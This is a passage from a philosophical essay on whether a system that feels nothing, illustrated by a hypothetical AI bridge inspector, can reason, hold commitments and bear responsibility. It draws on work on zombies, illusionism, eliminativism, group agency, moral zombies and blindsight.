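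Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, because people build and maintain them and choose the measure of error that guides their training. The bridge inspector isn't autonomous either, for the same reasons. Technicians keep it running, and it would keep running even if every bridge in the district collapsed. But it falls short because its continued existence doesn't depend on what it does, not because it feels nothing. If the enactivists are right that bacteria have norms, there can be norms without experience, since few people think that bacteria feel anything.

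Those biological norms fall well short of commitments. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that resembles sugar but can't feed it. Nobody could ask the bacterium to justify itself. In a discussion of Haugeland, Toribio distinguishes three ways a system can go wrong. It may malfunction, it may work properly but misrepresent something without being responsible for the mistake, or it may make a cognitive error, for which it is responsible. The bacterium's mistake seems to be of the second kind, and biology alone doesn't explain how any creature becomes capable of cognitive error.

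Survival can also conflict with truth. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, revives Edmund Husserl's argument that one can't reduce a theory's truth to facts of nature or to its survival value for those who hold it. A villager who wades across the river because she believes every bridge is about to collapse may outlive her neighbours, but most of her beliefs about bridges are false, and the engineer can give her reasons to drop them. Huemer thinks only social creatures who keep adjusting their behaviour to one another's can follow rules. He regards this mutual adjustment as a natural fact about human beings, but it involves a "we" that the bacterium doesn't have.

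Barandiaran and Almendros have a partial answer, because they think norms can come from self-sustaining habits as well as from metabolism. Someone who keeps acting as a philosopher becomes one, and then has standards to meet that are unrelated to staying alive, such as making a good contribution to a debate. This brings the account closer to reasoning. But an astrologer's habits sustain themselves equally well, and a habit of ignoring awkward evidence may last longer than a habit of facing it. Haugeland's scientist has to be willing to give up a practice because it is wrong, and a norm that comes from keeping the practice going can't explain why she should.

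Putting the bridge inspector's survival at stake would therefore not help much. Suppose the highway authority made it earn its own electricity and switched it off permanently after too many complaints. The inspector would then have a stake in every report, but its survival would depend on whether people complained, and a haulier is more likely to complain about a closed bridge than about an unnoticed crack.

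## Views on which the contrast disappears

Smithies, the Kantians and Haugeland disagree about what the bridge inspector lacks, but they all assume that the engineer has experiences and beliefs. Most of their opponents assume this too, and add that something else might do much of what she does without feeling anything. Some philosophers reject part of this picture. Functionalists about consciousness think that anything able to do everything the engineer does would also be conscious. Illusionists think that even she has no felt experience of the kind philosophers describe, and eliminative materialists think she has no beliefs.

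### Could anything do all this and feel nothing?

Most functionalists think a system's mental life depends partly on the detailed processing inside it. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that only the brain's inputs and outputs matter, along with how the outputs depend on the inputs.

Pelczar tests this on Blockhead, a creature from a thought experiment by Block. Surgeons replace someone's brain with a computer that runs a vast set of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists every possible pattern of signals from the senses, along with the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as it would have with the original brain, in any situation. Nobody could build this computer, since it would need more resources than the universe contains. Block thinks Blockhead has the intelligence of a toaster, but Pelczar thinks it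 has all the beliefs and intelligence of the original person.

Pelczar points out that people attribute beliefs to explain behaviour, and that the brain's input-output properties directly produce behaviour. He adds that natural selection favoured brains both for their intelligence and for how they made bodies behave, which suggests that the two are the same. He admits that a critic could accept all this and still insist that thinking requires the right internal processing, so his case depends on showing that nobody has given a good reason for this requirement.

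One proposed reason is that Blockhead only looks things up and never infers anything. Pelczar replies that inference consists in dependence between states. Suppose someone believes that the rooster is crowing and that the sun is about to rise if it crows, and concludes that the sun is about to rise. They have inferred this only if the conclusion depends on those two beliefs, and Blockhead's states depend on one another in the same pattern as a person's. Unlike Blockhead, a child copying a proof out of a book would be lost if someone changed a premise, even though the child also writes each line after the right one. One might still credit Blockhead's reasoning to whoever filled in the spreadsheets. The bridge inspector is easier to defend on this point because it works out its verdict from the measurements.

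To extend his view to consciousness, Pelczar adapts an argument by Chalmers:

1. Blocky's brain is just like yours, except that spreadsheets replace the part that handles vision. They send the rest of his brain the same signals that your visual cortex would send.
2. Suppose that his visual experience nevertheless differs from yours, or that he has none.
3. A switch can swap the spreadsheets for a natural visual cortex. Flipping it back and forth would then make his experience change repeatedly.
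4. His inputs and outputs would stay the same, so on Pelczar's account his beliefs would too. He would go on believing that his experience was steady.
5. No sane and sober person could be so wrong about their own experience, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Pelczar thinks that similar arguments work for every other kind of experience, and that Blockhead would therefore feel everything the original person felt. Such an argument is hard to accept when the switch replaces the parts of the brain that do the judging, because Smithies could say that nobody was judging anything while the spreadsheets were running, and so nobody was mistaken.

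Even if Pelczar's argument succeeds, his conclusion is only that the laws of nature guarantee the experience. He doesn't think experiences are physical properties, and he defines a person's cognitive properties as those the person would share with a zombie twin. This makes him a bifurcationist in Smithies's terms. He thinks experience always accompanies human reasoning but isn't part of what makes it reasoning. David Lewis and David Armstrong went further and identified experiences with states that play certain roles in producing behaviour. If they were right, an unfeeling duplicate of the engineer would be impossible under any laws of nature.

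The bridge inspector is far from being her duplicate. It reads photographs and discusses cracks, but it never gets hungry, flinches or enjoys food. Pelczar says that systems with similar input-output properties have similar mental properties, but he doesn't say how to measure the similarity. On Brandom's account, the inspector needs to make reports, draw conclusions from them, answer challenges and keep track of who has said what. None of this seems to require the organisation that goes with pain or taste. Some experience might go with judging, but the argument about Blocky can't establish that the inspector has it, because a system with no beliefs about its own experience can't have mistaken ones.

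Functionalism therefore rules out an unfeeling copy of a person much more clearly than it rules out an unfeeling reasoner. How clearly it rules out an unfeeling rational agent depends on what a rational agent must be able to do. If Helm is right that commitment requires patterns of resentment, guilt and trust, a system that met his requirement would resemble a person far more closely than a mere reasoner would, and a functionalist would have more reason to think that it felt something.

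### Perhaps nobody has felt experience

Pelczar's last step assumes that people would notice if their experience changed dramatically. Experiments on "change blindness" cast some doubt on this, because people can fail to see that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly masks the picture between changes. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, describes a dilemma that the philosopher Daniel Dennett draws from such cases. If the colours in these people's experience were changing all along, people can be badly wrong about their own experience. If the colours changed only when people noticed, experience begins to look like a product of their judgements.

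Dennett and Keith Frankish are illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but doesn't. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares phenomenal consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could rewrite physics, look for a known force that explains it, or, as Frankish recommends, look for the trick.

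When the engineer looks at a rusty girder, her brain enters a state that carries information about the girder, triggers associations and prepares her to react. On Frankish's account, introspection gives her only a partial and distorted view of this state. It runs the details together and represents them as a simple inner quality, the way rust looks to her. Frankish holds that nothing has that quality, but he doesn't deny that she sees the girder or that her state matters to her.

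One of Frankish's arguments is that if someone can fully explain why people believe in UFOs without mentioning any UFOs, that is a reason to discount the belief. A zombie would claim to have a rich inner life with as much conviction as the engineer, and from the same physical causes, so her conviction is no evidence that she has phenomenal consciousness. This argument works best against people who think experience is non-physical. Against everyone else, Frankish argues that when something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

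If Frankish is right, rational agents without phenomenal consciousness have existed for as long as people have. He accepts that people are zombies in the technical sense, but he rejects the usual description of zombies as dark inside. This is because he thinks having an inner life consists in representing one's own states to oneself, which a zombie would also do.

The obvious objection is that an illusion of experience is itself an experience. Someone who seems to themselves to be in pain is surely in pain, whereas a traveller can seem to see water where there is none. As Searle puts it, for consciousness the appearance is the reality. Frankish replies that "seeming" can mean two things. If seeming to have an experience means having another experience with the same feel, the objection is trivially correct. But he means that the engineer represents herself as having an experience with a certain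 feel, and a representation need not have the features it represents.

This shows that illusionism isn't a contradiction, but it doesn't make the view believable. Illusionists still have to explain how a brain state with no feel can make someone so sure that it has one. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, adds that they should also be able to explain why most people find illusionism absurd and can hardly take it seriously. Frankish offers a research programme and admits that it doesn't yet have a detailed theory of how the illusion arises.

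Part of Frankish's argument matters even to people who reject his conclusion. Suppose the engineer does have felt qualities and is directly aware of them, in a way that excludes error. Frankish points out that she still could not think about, remember or report them unless her mind also represented them. Smithies ties reasons to what people can discover by reflecting, and reflection seems to work with such representations, so it is unclear what the felt qualities add to them. Smithies could answer that the experience of seeing a crack justifies a belief about the crack before anyone reflects on it, but this is the claim his opponents dispute.

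Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, accepts that consciousness is an illusion but rejects Frankish's physicalism. He thinks physicalist illusionists leave people with no rational basis for their judgements about consciousness, and that they also undermine physics, because people arrived at their conception of the physical world through experience. Frankish replies that only the feel is illusory. The engineer can be right that the girder is reddish-brown, because evolution has made human vision a reliable guide to how surfaces reflect light. This is a good answer, but it makes her observations trustworthy for much the same reason Brandom gives, and that reason applies equally to an inspector with a well-tested camera.

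Under illusionism, the engineer and the inspector still differ, because the engineer has whatever machinery produces the illusion of consciousness and the inspector probably doesn't. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the illusion evolved because it gives creatures a new interest in their own existence. If so, someone who thinks commitment requires caring could say that commitment requires this machinery. That would be a claim about what the machinery does, and nothing in illusionism suggests that only an animal could have it.

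### Perhaps nobody believes anything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* defines an eliminativist about some type of thing as anyone who denies that it exists. By this definition, Hume was arguably an eliminativist about the self, and Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, is one about beliefs and desires. Churchland studied under Sellars, who told a story in which a character named Jones introduces thoughts as part of a theory, and Churchland adds that theories can be false.

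Churchland calls the everyday theory "folk psychology" and tries to state some of its laws. One is that anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will also believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. He compares this to the law that a body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass, except that the psychological law uses relations between propositions instead of relations between numbers.

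Churchland thinks folk psychology is a poor theory. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It can't explain how infants learn, because it describes learning as handling beliefs, which infants must first learn to do. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea, but have since had to stop applying it to most of nature. Churchland thinks they are hardly better at using it to explain one another than Sophocles was. He expects a completed neuroscience to replace folk psychology, much as astronomy replaced the idea of a sphere of stars that turns daily.

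Churchland concedes that these failures don't yet show that the theory is false. Some of them hardly count against it, since few people ever supposed that beliefs explain how the eyes judge depth. Churchland treats talk of belief as a way of predicting behaviour, but people also use it to assess reasoning. If a planet departs from its predicted path, astronomers look for an error in their theory or their data. But if an engineer accepts that cracked girders are unsafe and that this girder is cracked, and then calls it safe, her colleagues tell her that she has made a mistake instead of revising a law of psychology.

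In Sellars's story, people could hold one another to their claims before Jones gave them the concept of a thought. Commitments of this kind might survive even if there were no beliefs and folk psychology were abandoned, provided that people could still make claims.

In *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1988) argues that concepts such as belief and meaning are indispensable to inquiry. Churchland wants readers to accept eliminativism, the thesis that there are no beliefs, because of the evidence for it. Baker replies that to accept a thesis is to believe it, and to assert it sincerely is to express a belief. If eliminativism is true, then nobody has ever accepted or asserted it, and Churchland's paper is only a set of meaningless marks. *Yes, Eliminative Materialism Is Self‐Defeating* (Slagle, 2019) extends the charge to anyone who even contemplates eliminativism. Baker also uses Metzinger's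 theory of the first-person perspective to ask whether a well-confirmed scientific theory could be self-defeating.

Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that this begs the question. Paul Churchland compares it to a defence of vitalism, the old theory that living things contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might say that if there were no vital spirit, the person denying it would be dead and their words would mean nothing. This assumes that being alive requires a vital spirit, which is the point in dispute. Baker similarly assumes that asserting something requires having beliefs.

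Eliminativism, which denies that beliefs exist, can be defended against the charge that it contradicts itself. Churchland can use folk psychology to argue against folk psychology, just as a mathematician can assume that there is a largest prime number to prove that there isn't one. But the mathematician then asserts a conclusion, and Churchland has to explain what he is doing when he reaches his. Biologists eventually explained life without a vital spirit, but eliminativists have no comparable account of how someone can make a claim without beliefs.

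Any such account would have to distinguish a claim from a noise, and a claim with evidence behind it from one without. These are close to Brandom's distinctions between having a commitment and having none, and between being entitled to it and not. An eliminativist who argues for the view can therefore give up belief more easily than commitment. Other philosophers disagree about how damaging the charge of self-defeat is. Tümkaya thinks eliminativism survives most criticisms. Lycan rejects eliminativism but doesn't rely on that charge. He thinks a powerful defence of beliefs can start from the fact that people find them in themselves by introspection.

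### Can truth still bind anyone?

In *Nihil Unbound* (2007), written before his reply to Habermas, Brassier sided with Churchland against the manifest image. He gave up the idea that a true thought corresponds to the world, but objected that Churchland couldn't explain what makes the new theory of the mind better than the old one. If "better" means that it helps organisms cope, nothing guarantees that a brain of the kind Churchland describes would cope better. Brassier wanted thought to fit reality in some other way, which he called "adequation without correspondence", and he later told an interviewer that he was a nihilist because he still believed in truth.

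The philosopher Patrick Gamez objects that Brassier's nihilism keeps a kind of authority it should have given up. The nihilist, for Brassier, holds that the world described by science contains no values or purposes, and that people ought to face this fact however unbearable they find it. Gamez follows Friedrich Nietzsche in tracing this "ought" back to religious morality, which taught people to submit to something outside themselves. He argues that Brassier treats truth as a binding norm even though nothing in the valueless world Brassier describes could make it binding.

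Gamez's own solution draws on the philosopher Huw Price. To say that it is true that the girder is cracked is just to say that the girder is cracked. Speakers need the word "true" because they disagree. Without it, two inspectors with different verdicts could not treat each other as mistaken. Gamez thinks that the facts have authority over people only because people first hold one another accountable for what they say.

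A Sellarsian can accept much of this and still leave the question of what exists to science. Recognising someone as a person adds nothing to a scientific description of them. Similarly, saying that an engineer ought to report a crack doesn't describe another part of the bridge. The Sellarsian can keep truth as a norm in the same way, but can't derive its authority from the facts. As with Brandom's scorekeepers, an explanation of why anyone ought to correct a false report will include other things people ought to do.

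A highway authority that bound itself to the truth could release itself by no longer correcting false reports. Bridges would then collapse, which would show that the policy was disastrous, but not that it had broken a law of nature. An engineer can't release herself so easily while she goes on making reports. If she says that a bridge is safe but that truth doesn't bind her, the drivers who relied on her can still complain that the bridge wasn't safe.

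The complaint has a point only if something in her can keep track of what she has said and respond to correction. Neuroscientists could in principle discover that nothing in her brain does this, and then it would be hard to see what her colleagues were criticising. But the patterns of activity across networks of neurons that Churchland proposes in place of beliefs could still do this. If one of these patterns leads her to drop a verdict because the survey was wrong, it does what the norm requires, whether or not neuroscientists call it a belief. The bridge inspector could have a state that does the same.

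## Whether a commitment needs someone who can be held responsible

A system that drops its verdict because the survey was wrong does part of what a committed speaker does, but it may still seem odd to say that the verdict binds the system. A commitment is something that others can rightly criticise the committed party for breaking. If the system approves a bridge that collapses, the victims' families will want someone to answer for the collapse, and they will probably turn to the highway authority or the programmers. If people can hold only the programmers responsible, perhaps only the programmers were committed.

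### Criticism, blame and sanctions

This argument treats being open to criticism, being blameworthy and being open to sanctions as the same thing. Suppose an engineer reads a smudged 4 as a 9 and declares a sound bridge unsafe. Her colleagues can correct her, and she then has to defend her claim or take it back. But nobody should blame her if anyone would have misread the figure. Another engineer knowingly signs a false report the day before she dies. She deserves blame, though no one can fine her or take away her licence. Those who deserve no blame can also face sanctions. Under strict liability, a food company has to pay for the harm its products do even if it took every reasonable care.

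On Brandom's account, in which speakers keep score of one another's claims, a commitment requires only openness to criticism. Both engineers were committed to their reports, although one was blameless and the other was beyond punishment. But both were the kind of being that can deserve blame and suffer sanctions. Something that could never deserve blame or suffer sanctions might not be open to criticism at all. Courts and companies are a useful test case because people criticise, blame and fine them, though few people think they feel anything.

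### A verdict that no judge accepts

Christian List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) defends the view, which he developed with Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), that some organised groups are agents in their own right. List says an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the capacity to act on both. Even a thermostat can qualify, so this is agency in the thin sense. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which gives us a provisional reason to believe they are.

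The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was always an indirect way of talking about its members. To say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. This may be true of the working class, but List gives an example of a group it doesn't fit. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if the contract was valid, it prohibited a certain action, and he took that action.

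| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 1, for instance, thinks that the defendant did what the contract prohibited but that the contract was invalid. But if the court adopted the majority's answer to every question, it would accept all three conditions for liability and still deny that he was liable.

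The judges can avoid this by voting only on the three conditions and letting the court's verdict follow from the results. The court then finds the defendant liable, although all three judges think he isn't. A different procedure might avoid this particular outcome, but List says the problem is general. A democratic group that wants consistent views on logically connected issues can't always follow its majority on every issue.

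The group therefore has to manage its own commitments. Suppose the court settles the three conditions at separate hearings before turning to liability. All the judges want to find for the defendant, but the court has already accepted everything that makes him liable. It must either find against him or reopen an earlier finding. The judges' opinions don't settle which finding to reopen, because Judge 1 would reopen the one about validity, Judge 2 the one about what the contract prohibited, and Judge 3 the one about what the defendant did. If the court simply announced that he wasn't liable, a lawyer could accuse the court, but not any individual judge, of self-contradiction.

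Deserving blame requires more than keeping one's claims consistent. List thinks a group deserves blame only if it can judge its own choices right or wrong and act on those judgements, and has access to the relevant information and control over what it does. He sees no reason why a company couldn't have procedures that meet these conditions.

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List warns that this gap alone doesn't justify blaming the company itself, since people can also die in a freak stampede for which nobody is to blame. The company must first meet his conditions. If it does, a court can fine it or restrict its operations, because it has money to lose and plans that can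 be blocked.

### Does a company feel anything?

List (2015) argues in *What is it like to be a group agent?* that groups can be aware of things in the functional sense that Block calls access consciousness. The FBI, for example, is aware of a piece of evidence if it has an explicit belief about that evidence and can report and use the belief. But List thinks that groups have little or no phenomenal consciousness.

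His argument depends on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed. According to this theory, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures this dependence. To calculate Φ in the simplified version List uses, we divide the system into two parts, A and B. We fix A's present state, set B's at random, and measure how unpredictable A's next state becomes. We then swap A and B, repeat the measurement, and add the two results. Φ is this sum for the division where the two parts depend on each other least, after an adjustment for their size. A row of lamps that each switch on and off independently has a Φ of zero, because randomising some of them makes no difference to the rest.

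List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in groups. Large organisations consist of fairly self-contained departments. Even on a board of directors, if some members started to act at random, the others would carry on in a reasonably orderly way. And most of a group's information processing happens inside its members' heads rather than between them. The theory also postulates that when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. An employee's brain presumably has a higher Φ than the company, so this would rule out a conscious company altogether.

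These are estimates, because Φ is extremely hard to calculate for a complex system. The theory is also controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a possible system that only does mechanical number-crunching and still has a very high Φ. List can accept this example, because he only needs a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. It would be a bigger problem for him if a high Φ weren't necessary either. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if it has a central exchange that collects information and makes it available throughout the system. List admits that a group could have one, but he doubts that this theory explains felt experience.

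Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, lists Kammerer and Tononi among those who disagree. If Schwitzgebel is right, some groups may not be examples of agents without feeling. Most people would probably find List's conclusion more believable than the theory he uses to reach it. List cites a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which participants were much less willing to attribute conscious feelings than intentions to groups.

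### What the members contribute

A critic could agree that a court feels nothing but insist that it can reason only because its judges are conscious. On this view, someone has to understand what a contract is and notice when a verdict conflicts with earlier findings. Madva finds it plausible that a group made up entirely of zombies could not bear responsibility in the way ordinary groups do.

The voting example answers part of this objection. The court can't have borrowed its verdict from the judges, because none of them accepts it. But it does seem to borrow its ability to reason from them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List discusses this worry about what Pettit calls "conversability", the ability to respond to reasons and give them. List replies that how a group becomes conversable doesn't matter, as long as the group as a whole is. Different mechanisms could produce the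 same ability, and a system with no conscious parts would need a different mechanism from a court's.

This reply could apply to the bridge inspector, but it assumes that a mechanism without consciousness would work, which the critic denies. Still, the court example makes the critic's view harder to state. If the court has commitments and feels nothing, then something can have commitments without feeling anything itself. The critic can then claim only that someone involved must have feelings. The inspector's case meets that condition too, since conscious people built the inspector and a conscious engineer argues with it.

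List points out that people are parts of a group but usually only causes of a machine. The critic could therefore say that only feelings in a system's own parts count. It is hard to see why feelings in the parts should matter so much, since the court's procedure uses the judges' answers to the three questions regardless of how it felt to reach them. The critic needs an independent argument that nobody could reach such answers without feeling anything, and Smithies's argument about belief is the obvious candidate.

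In one respect, the inspector's views are more clearly its own than the court's are. The judges' views and the court's procedure together determine the court's views, so List needs the voting results to show that the court's views aren't just the judges' views. No human's opinions determine the inspector's verdict in this way. Its designers influenced it, as parents influence their children, but people don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do.

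### Zombies, Vera and Zed

Neil Levy's claim that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility fits well with List's view of companies. Madva reconstructs Levy's argument roughly as follows:

1. Zombies lack phenomenal consciousness.
2. Zombies can do everything that people can do.
3. People can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, such as deliberating and controlling their actions.
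4. So zombies can also do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, and phenomenal consciousness isn't necessary for it.

Levy thinks access is still necessary, and he uses this requirement to judge difficult cases, such as what people do while sleepwalking.

Madva objects that the second step assumes what Levy has to prove. He draws on P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), which explains responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and holds that these attitudes are partly feelings. A zombie may shout that she will never forgive you, but she feels no resentment, so people can do something she can't. He also thinks it would be absurd to blame her wholeheartedly, since she could never feel hurt by it.

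Madva supports this with two cases. Vera behaves like everyone else, but blame gives her the pleasant glow that other people get from praise, and praise stings. Madva's intuition is that this makes her less responsible when she behaves badly and more admirable when she behaves well. Zed suffers from bouts of "inzombia", during which he feels nothing but acts just as he normally would. During one bout, he tells a close friend, with tears in his eyes, that words can't express how sorry he is. When the friend learns that he felt nothing, she may feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed has apologised at all.

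Zed's case is persuasive about apologies, because an apology is supposed to express remorse, but less persuasive about promises. In another version, Zed proposes marriage during a bout of inzombia. His fiancée might well want him to ask again. But if she accepts and he marries someone else a month later, he can't excuse himself by saying that he felt nothing when he proposed. He remembers what he said, and she relied on it. This doesn't show that a permanent zombie could make a promise, since Zed's word may bind him only because he is usually conscious.

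Many people seem to share Madva's view of responsibility. He cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which participants imagined humanoid machines that acted just like people but had no conscious sensations. Participants tended to say that the machines would not be morally responsible for acting badly. Levy links responsibility to whether resentment and similar attitudes are appropriate, so he probably has to deny that these attitudes must involve feeling.

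Madva admits that his own side also relies on intuition, and he grants that zombies would be exactly as reliable as people at picking out what deserves praise or blame. That reliability matters for commitments that have little to do with resentment. If a zombie engineer tells a colleague that his figures don't add up, she will be right as often as a conscious engineer would be, and he still has to correct the figures even if she can't resent his carelessness.

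### Can something that feels nothing have values?

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that moral agency depends on sentience, the ability to feel. She says that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. An algorithm could have a list of "values" and give each a numerical weight, but Véliz holds that something that doesn't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

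In its summary of her paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions the outrage over racist results from Google's VisionAI, a program that analyses images. People blamed those who designed and deployed the program, not the program itself. They were surely right, but VisionAI also couldn't defend or reconsider its results, so the example doesn't show that its lack of feeling was the reason it couldn't be held responsible.

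Véliz's point about pain is stronger. A system that had never felt anything could learn that burns make people scream and try to avoid being burned, and still not grasp what is bad about it. An engineer who has never had a migraine can understand why she shouldn't assign night shifts to a colleague who gets them, but she has had other pains to compare it with, and the bridge inspector has not. It could still treat the fact that something hurts people as a reason against doing it, though Véliz would have to say that this was only an entry on its list.

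Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, leave more room for a moral agent that feels nothing. They start from what Kenneth Himma calls the standard view, on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know what morality requires, both of which require consciousness. They then compare three toasters. The first burns people's hands and the second has a warning light because its designers wanted to prevent burns, but neither is a moral agent. The third turns on its light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people.

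Even the third toaster would be a very limited agent, since it can only make toast and operate a light. But Formosa and his co-authors imagine a non-conscious system that identifies the moral considerations in a wide range of new situations, weighs conflicting principles and acts on the result. It might learn from examples, with ethical rules guiding its training. They think such a system might count as a limited moral agent, though they are exploring this possibility and don't claim to refute Himma. They concede that the system might only appear to deliberate, an objection Véliz could also raise about the third toaster.

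They also distinguish a moral agent from a moral patient, which is a being that others can have duties towards. On their view, being a moral patient requires consciousness, so their imagined system could do wrong but nobody could wrong it. List similarly says that companies can be responsible for what they do but don't matter in themselves, so they should have only the rights that serve the interests of people and perhaps animals.

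A non-conscious agent would be hard to punish. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, argues that a machine can't be held responsible because it can't be punished. List quotes him in support of restricting such weapons. An engineer who signs a false report and dies the next day is responsible even though nobody can punish her, but Sparrow could reply that she would have been punishable if she had lived. Whether a machine could be punished depends partly on what punishment is. If it has to involve suffering, a machine that feels nothing can't be punished, and neither can a company, although its shareholders may suffer when a court fines it. If losing money or a licence is enough, a machine that has either one can be punished.

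### Moral commitments and other commitments

Véliz's argument concerns moral reasons, and the length of a crack isn't a moral matter. Nobody needs to know what pain is like to see that a crack can't be both ten and twelve centimetres long. If she is right, the bridge inspector could still commit itself to its measurements and to the claim that a loaded lorry can't safely cross. But when villagers objected that closing the bridge would cut them off from the hospital, it wouldn't understand why the delay mattered, even if it could calculate how many minutes an ambulance would lose and correct the figure if it had used the wrong route.

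Madva raises a doubt that would apply to every commitment. He asks whether a zombie could understand what a reason is, moral or otherwise, without knowing what it's like to take something as a reason. If it couldn't, it would not be committed even to its measurements. He refers to Smithies here, and the doubt is only as strong as Smithies's case for tying rationality to experience. Madva's remarks about resentment and Véliz's about pain don't strengthen it.

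Moral commitments are hard to separate from other commitments, because telling people things has a moral side. Drivers who ask whether a bridge is safe rely on the answer, and someone who answers carelessly wrongs them as well as misinforming them. If the inspector can't deserve blame, the drivers can't accuse it of wronging them. They can still show that its report was false, and it would have to withdraw the report. For systems that aren't fit to be held responsible, List suggests making the owners or operators strictly liable. The highway authority would then have to compensate the drivers even if it had done nothing wrong, but the inspector would still have to withdraw its false report.

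## What people can do without awareness

Withdrawing a false report takes some ability to use evidence, and psychologists have long studied how much people can do with evidence they aren't aware of. If someone can do a task without experiencing the information it depends on, the task doesn't require that experience. A failure proves much less, since a pocket calculator can multiply two six-digit numbers, which people can't do without paying attention. These experiments can therefore show what consciousness does in people, but not what every possible reasoner needs. Even a success is limited evidence, because the participants are awake and conscious of much else.

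### Guessing in the blind field

GY, the most studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in a traffic accident when he was eight. He said that he had lost all vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* describes the forced-choice tests that made such patients famous, in which the experimenter shows something in the blind field and insists on an answer even if the patient reports seeing nothing. A patient known as DB could tell Xs from Os in this way, and in some conditions GY could tell which way something was moving almost every time. Weiskrantz, who carried out much of the early research, reports that patients still call themselves blind in that field and say they are "just guessing".

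A blindsight patient known as TN, who is blind on both sides, walked down a corridor unaided and avoided the obstacles in it. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes a monkey, Helen, who had lost her primary visual cortex and eventually ran around an arena picking up peanuts. These cases are evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that patients never use information from the blind field unless someone prompts them. The psychologist Anthony Marcel, for example, wrote that even a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water there. But even when patients walk around a chair in the blind field, they don't normally cite the chair as a reason for what they did.

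GY also had trouble applying a rule to what he couldn't see, even when it influenced his answers. Persaud and Cowey showed him a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his visual field and asked him to say where it was not. When a high-contrast patch appeared in his blind field, he wrongly named its actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as he named it when asked where the patch was (64%).

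Phillips thinks that GY has faint and unusual visual experiences, but that GY is very cautious about calling them seeing. Whether people say they saw something depends on how strong the sensory signal is and how strong they require it to be. A cautious person may say no to a weak signal and still answer correctly when forced to choose. GY reported almost nothing in his blind field when researchers told him to press a button whenever he saw something, but he responded over large parts of the same area when they told him to press it whenever he was aware of something. Phillips suggests that in Persaud and Cowey's test GY reversed his answer only when he was confident that he had seen the patch.

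In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply with an experiment that weakened the images on GY's good side until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he doesn't seem to have been more cautious about them overall. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on that side. He apparently knew his guesses were good overall but couldn't tell which ones were. Phillips points out that people can perform equally well while having different experiences, as when a colour-blind person recognises a stop light by its position.

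Some residual experience seems common. All eight patients in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported some vision or sensation in the blind field, and four reported it often. Michel and Lau accept that such experiences occur, but argue that a vague feeling of something being there can't explain how a patient tells a horizontal line from a vertical one. If they are right, GY could defend a guess by citing his track record but could say nothing about that particular guess.

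### The eye and the hand

Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the brain uses partly separate pathways for conscious perception and for guiding action. Their best-known patient, DF, had brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning. She couldn't say which way a slot was tilted, but she turned a card to the correct angle when she put it through.

Healthy people seemed to show a similar split. In the Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale asked people to pick up such discs, and measured the gap between finger and thumb as the hand approached. The gap mostly matched the disc's true size, suggesting that the illusion changed how large the disc looked but had little effect on the grasp.

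Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the two tasks weren't comparable, because people had judged two discs against each other but reached for only one. When they matched the tasks, the illusion affected grip about as much as judgement. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories and reported in 2016 that the illusion affects grasping. They also ruled out the suggestion that this happened only because the fingers were avoiding the surrounding circles.

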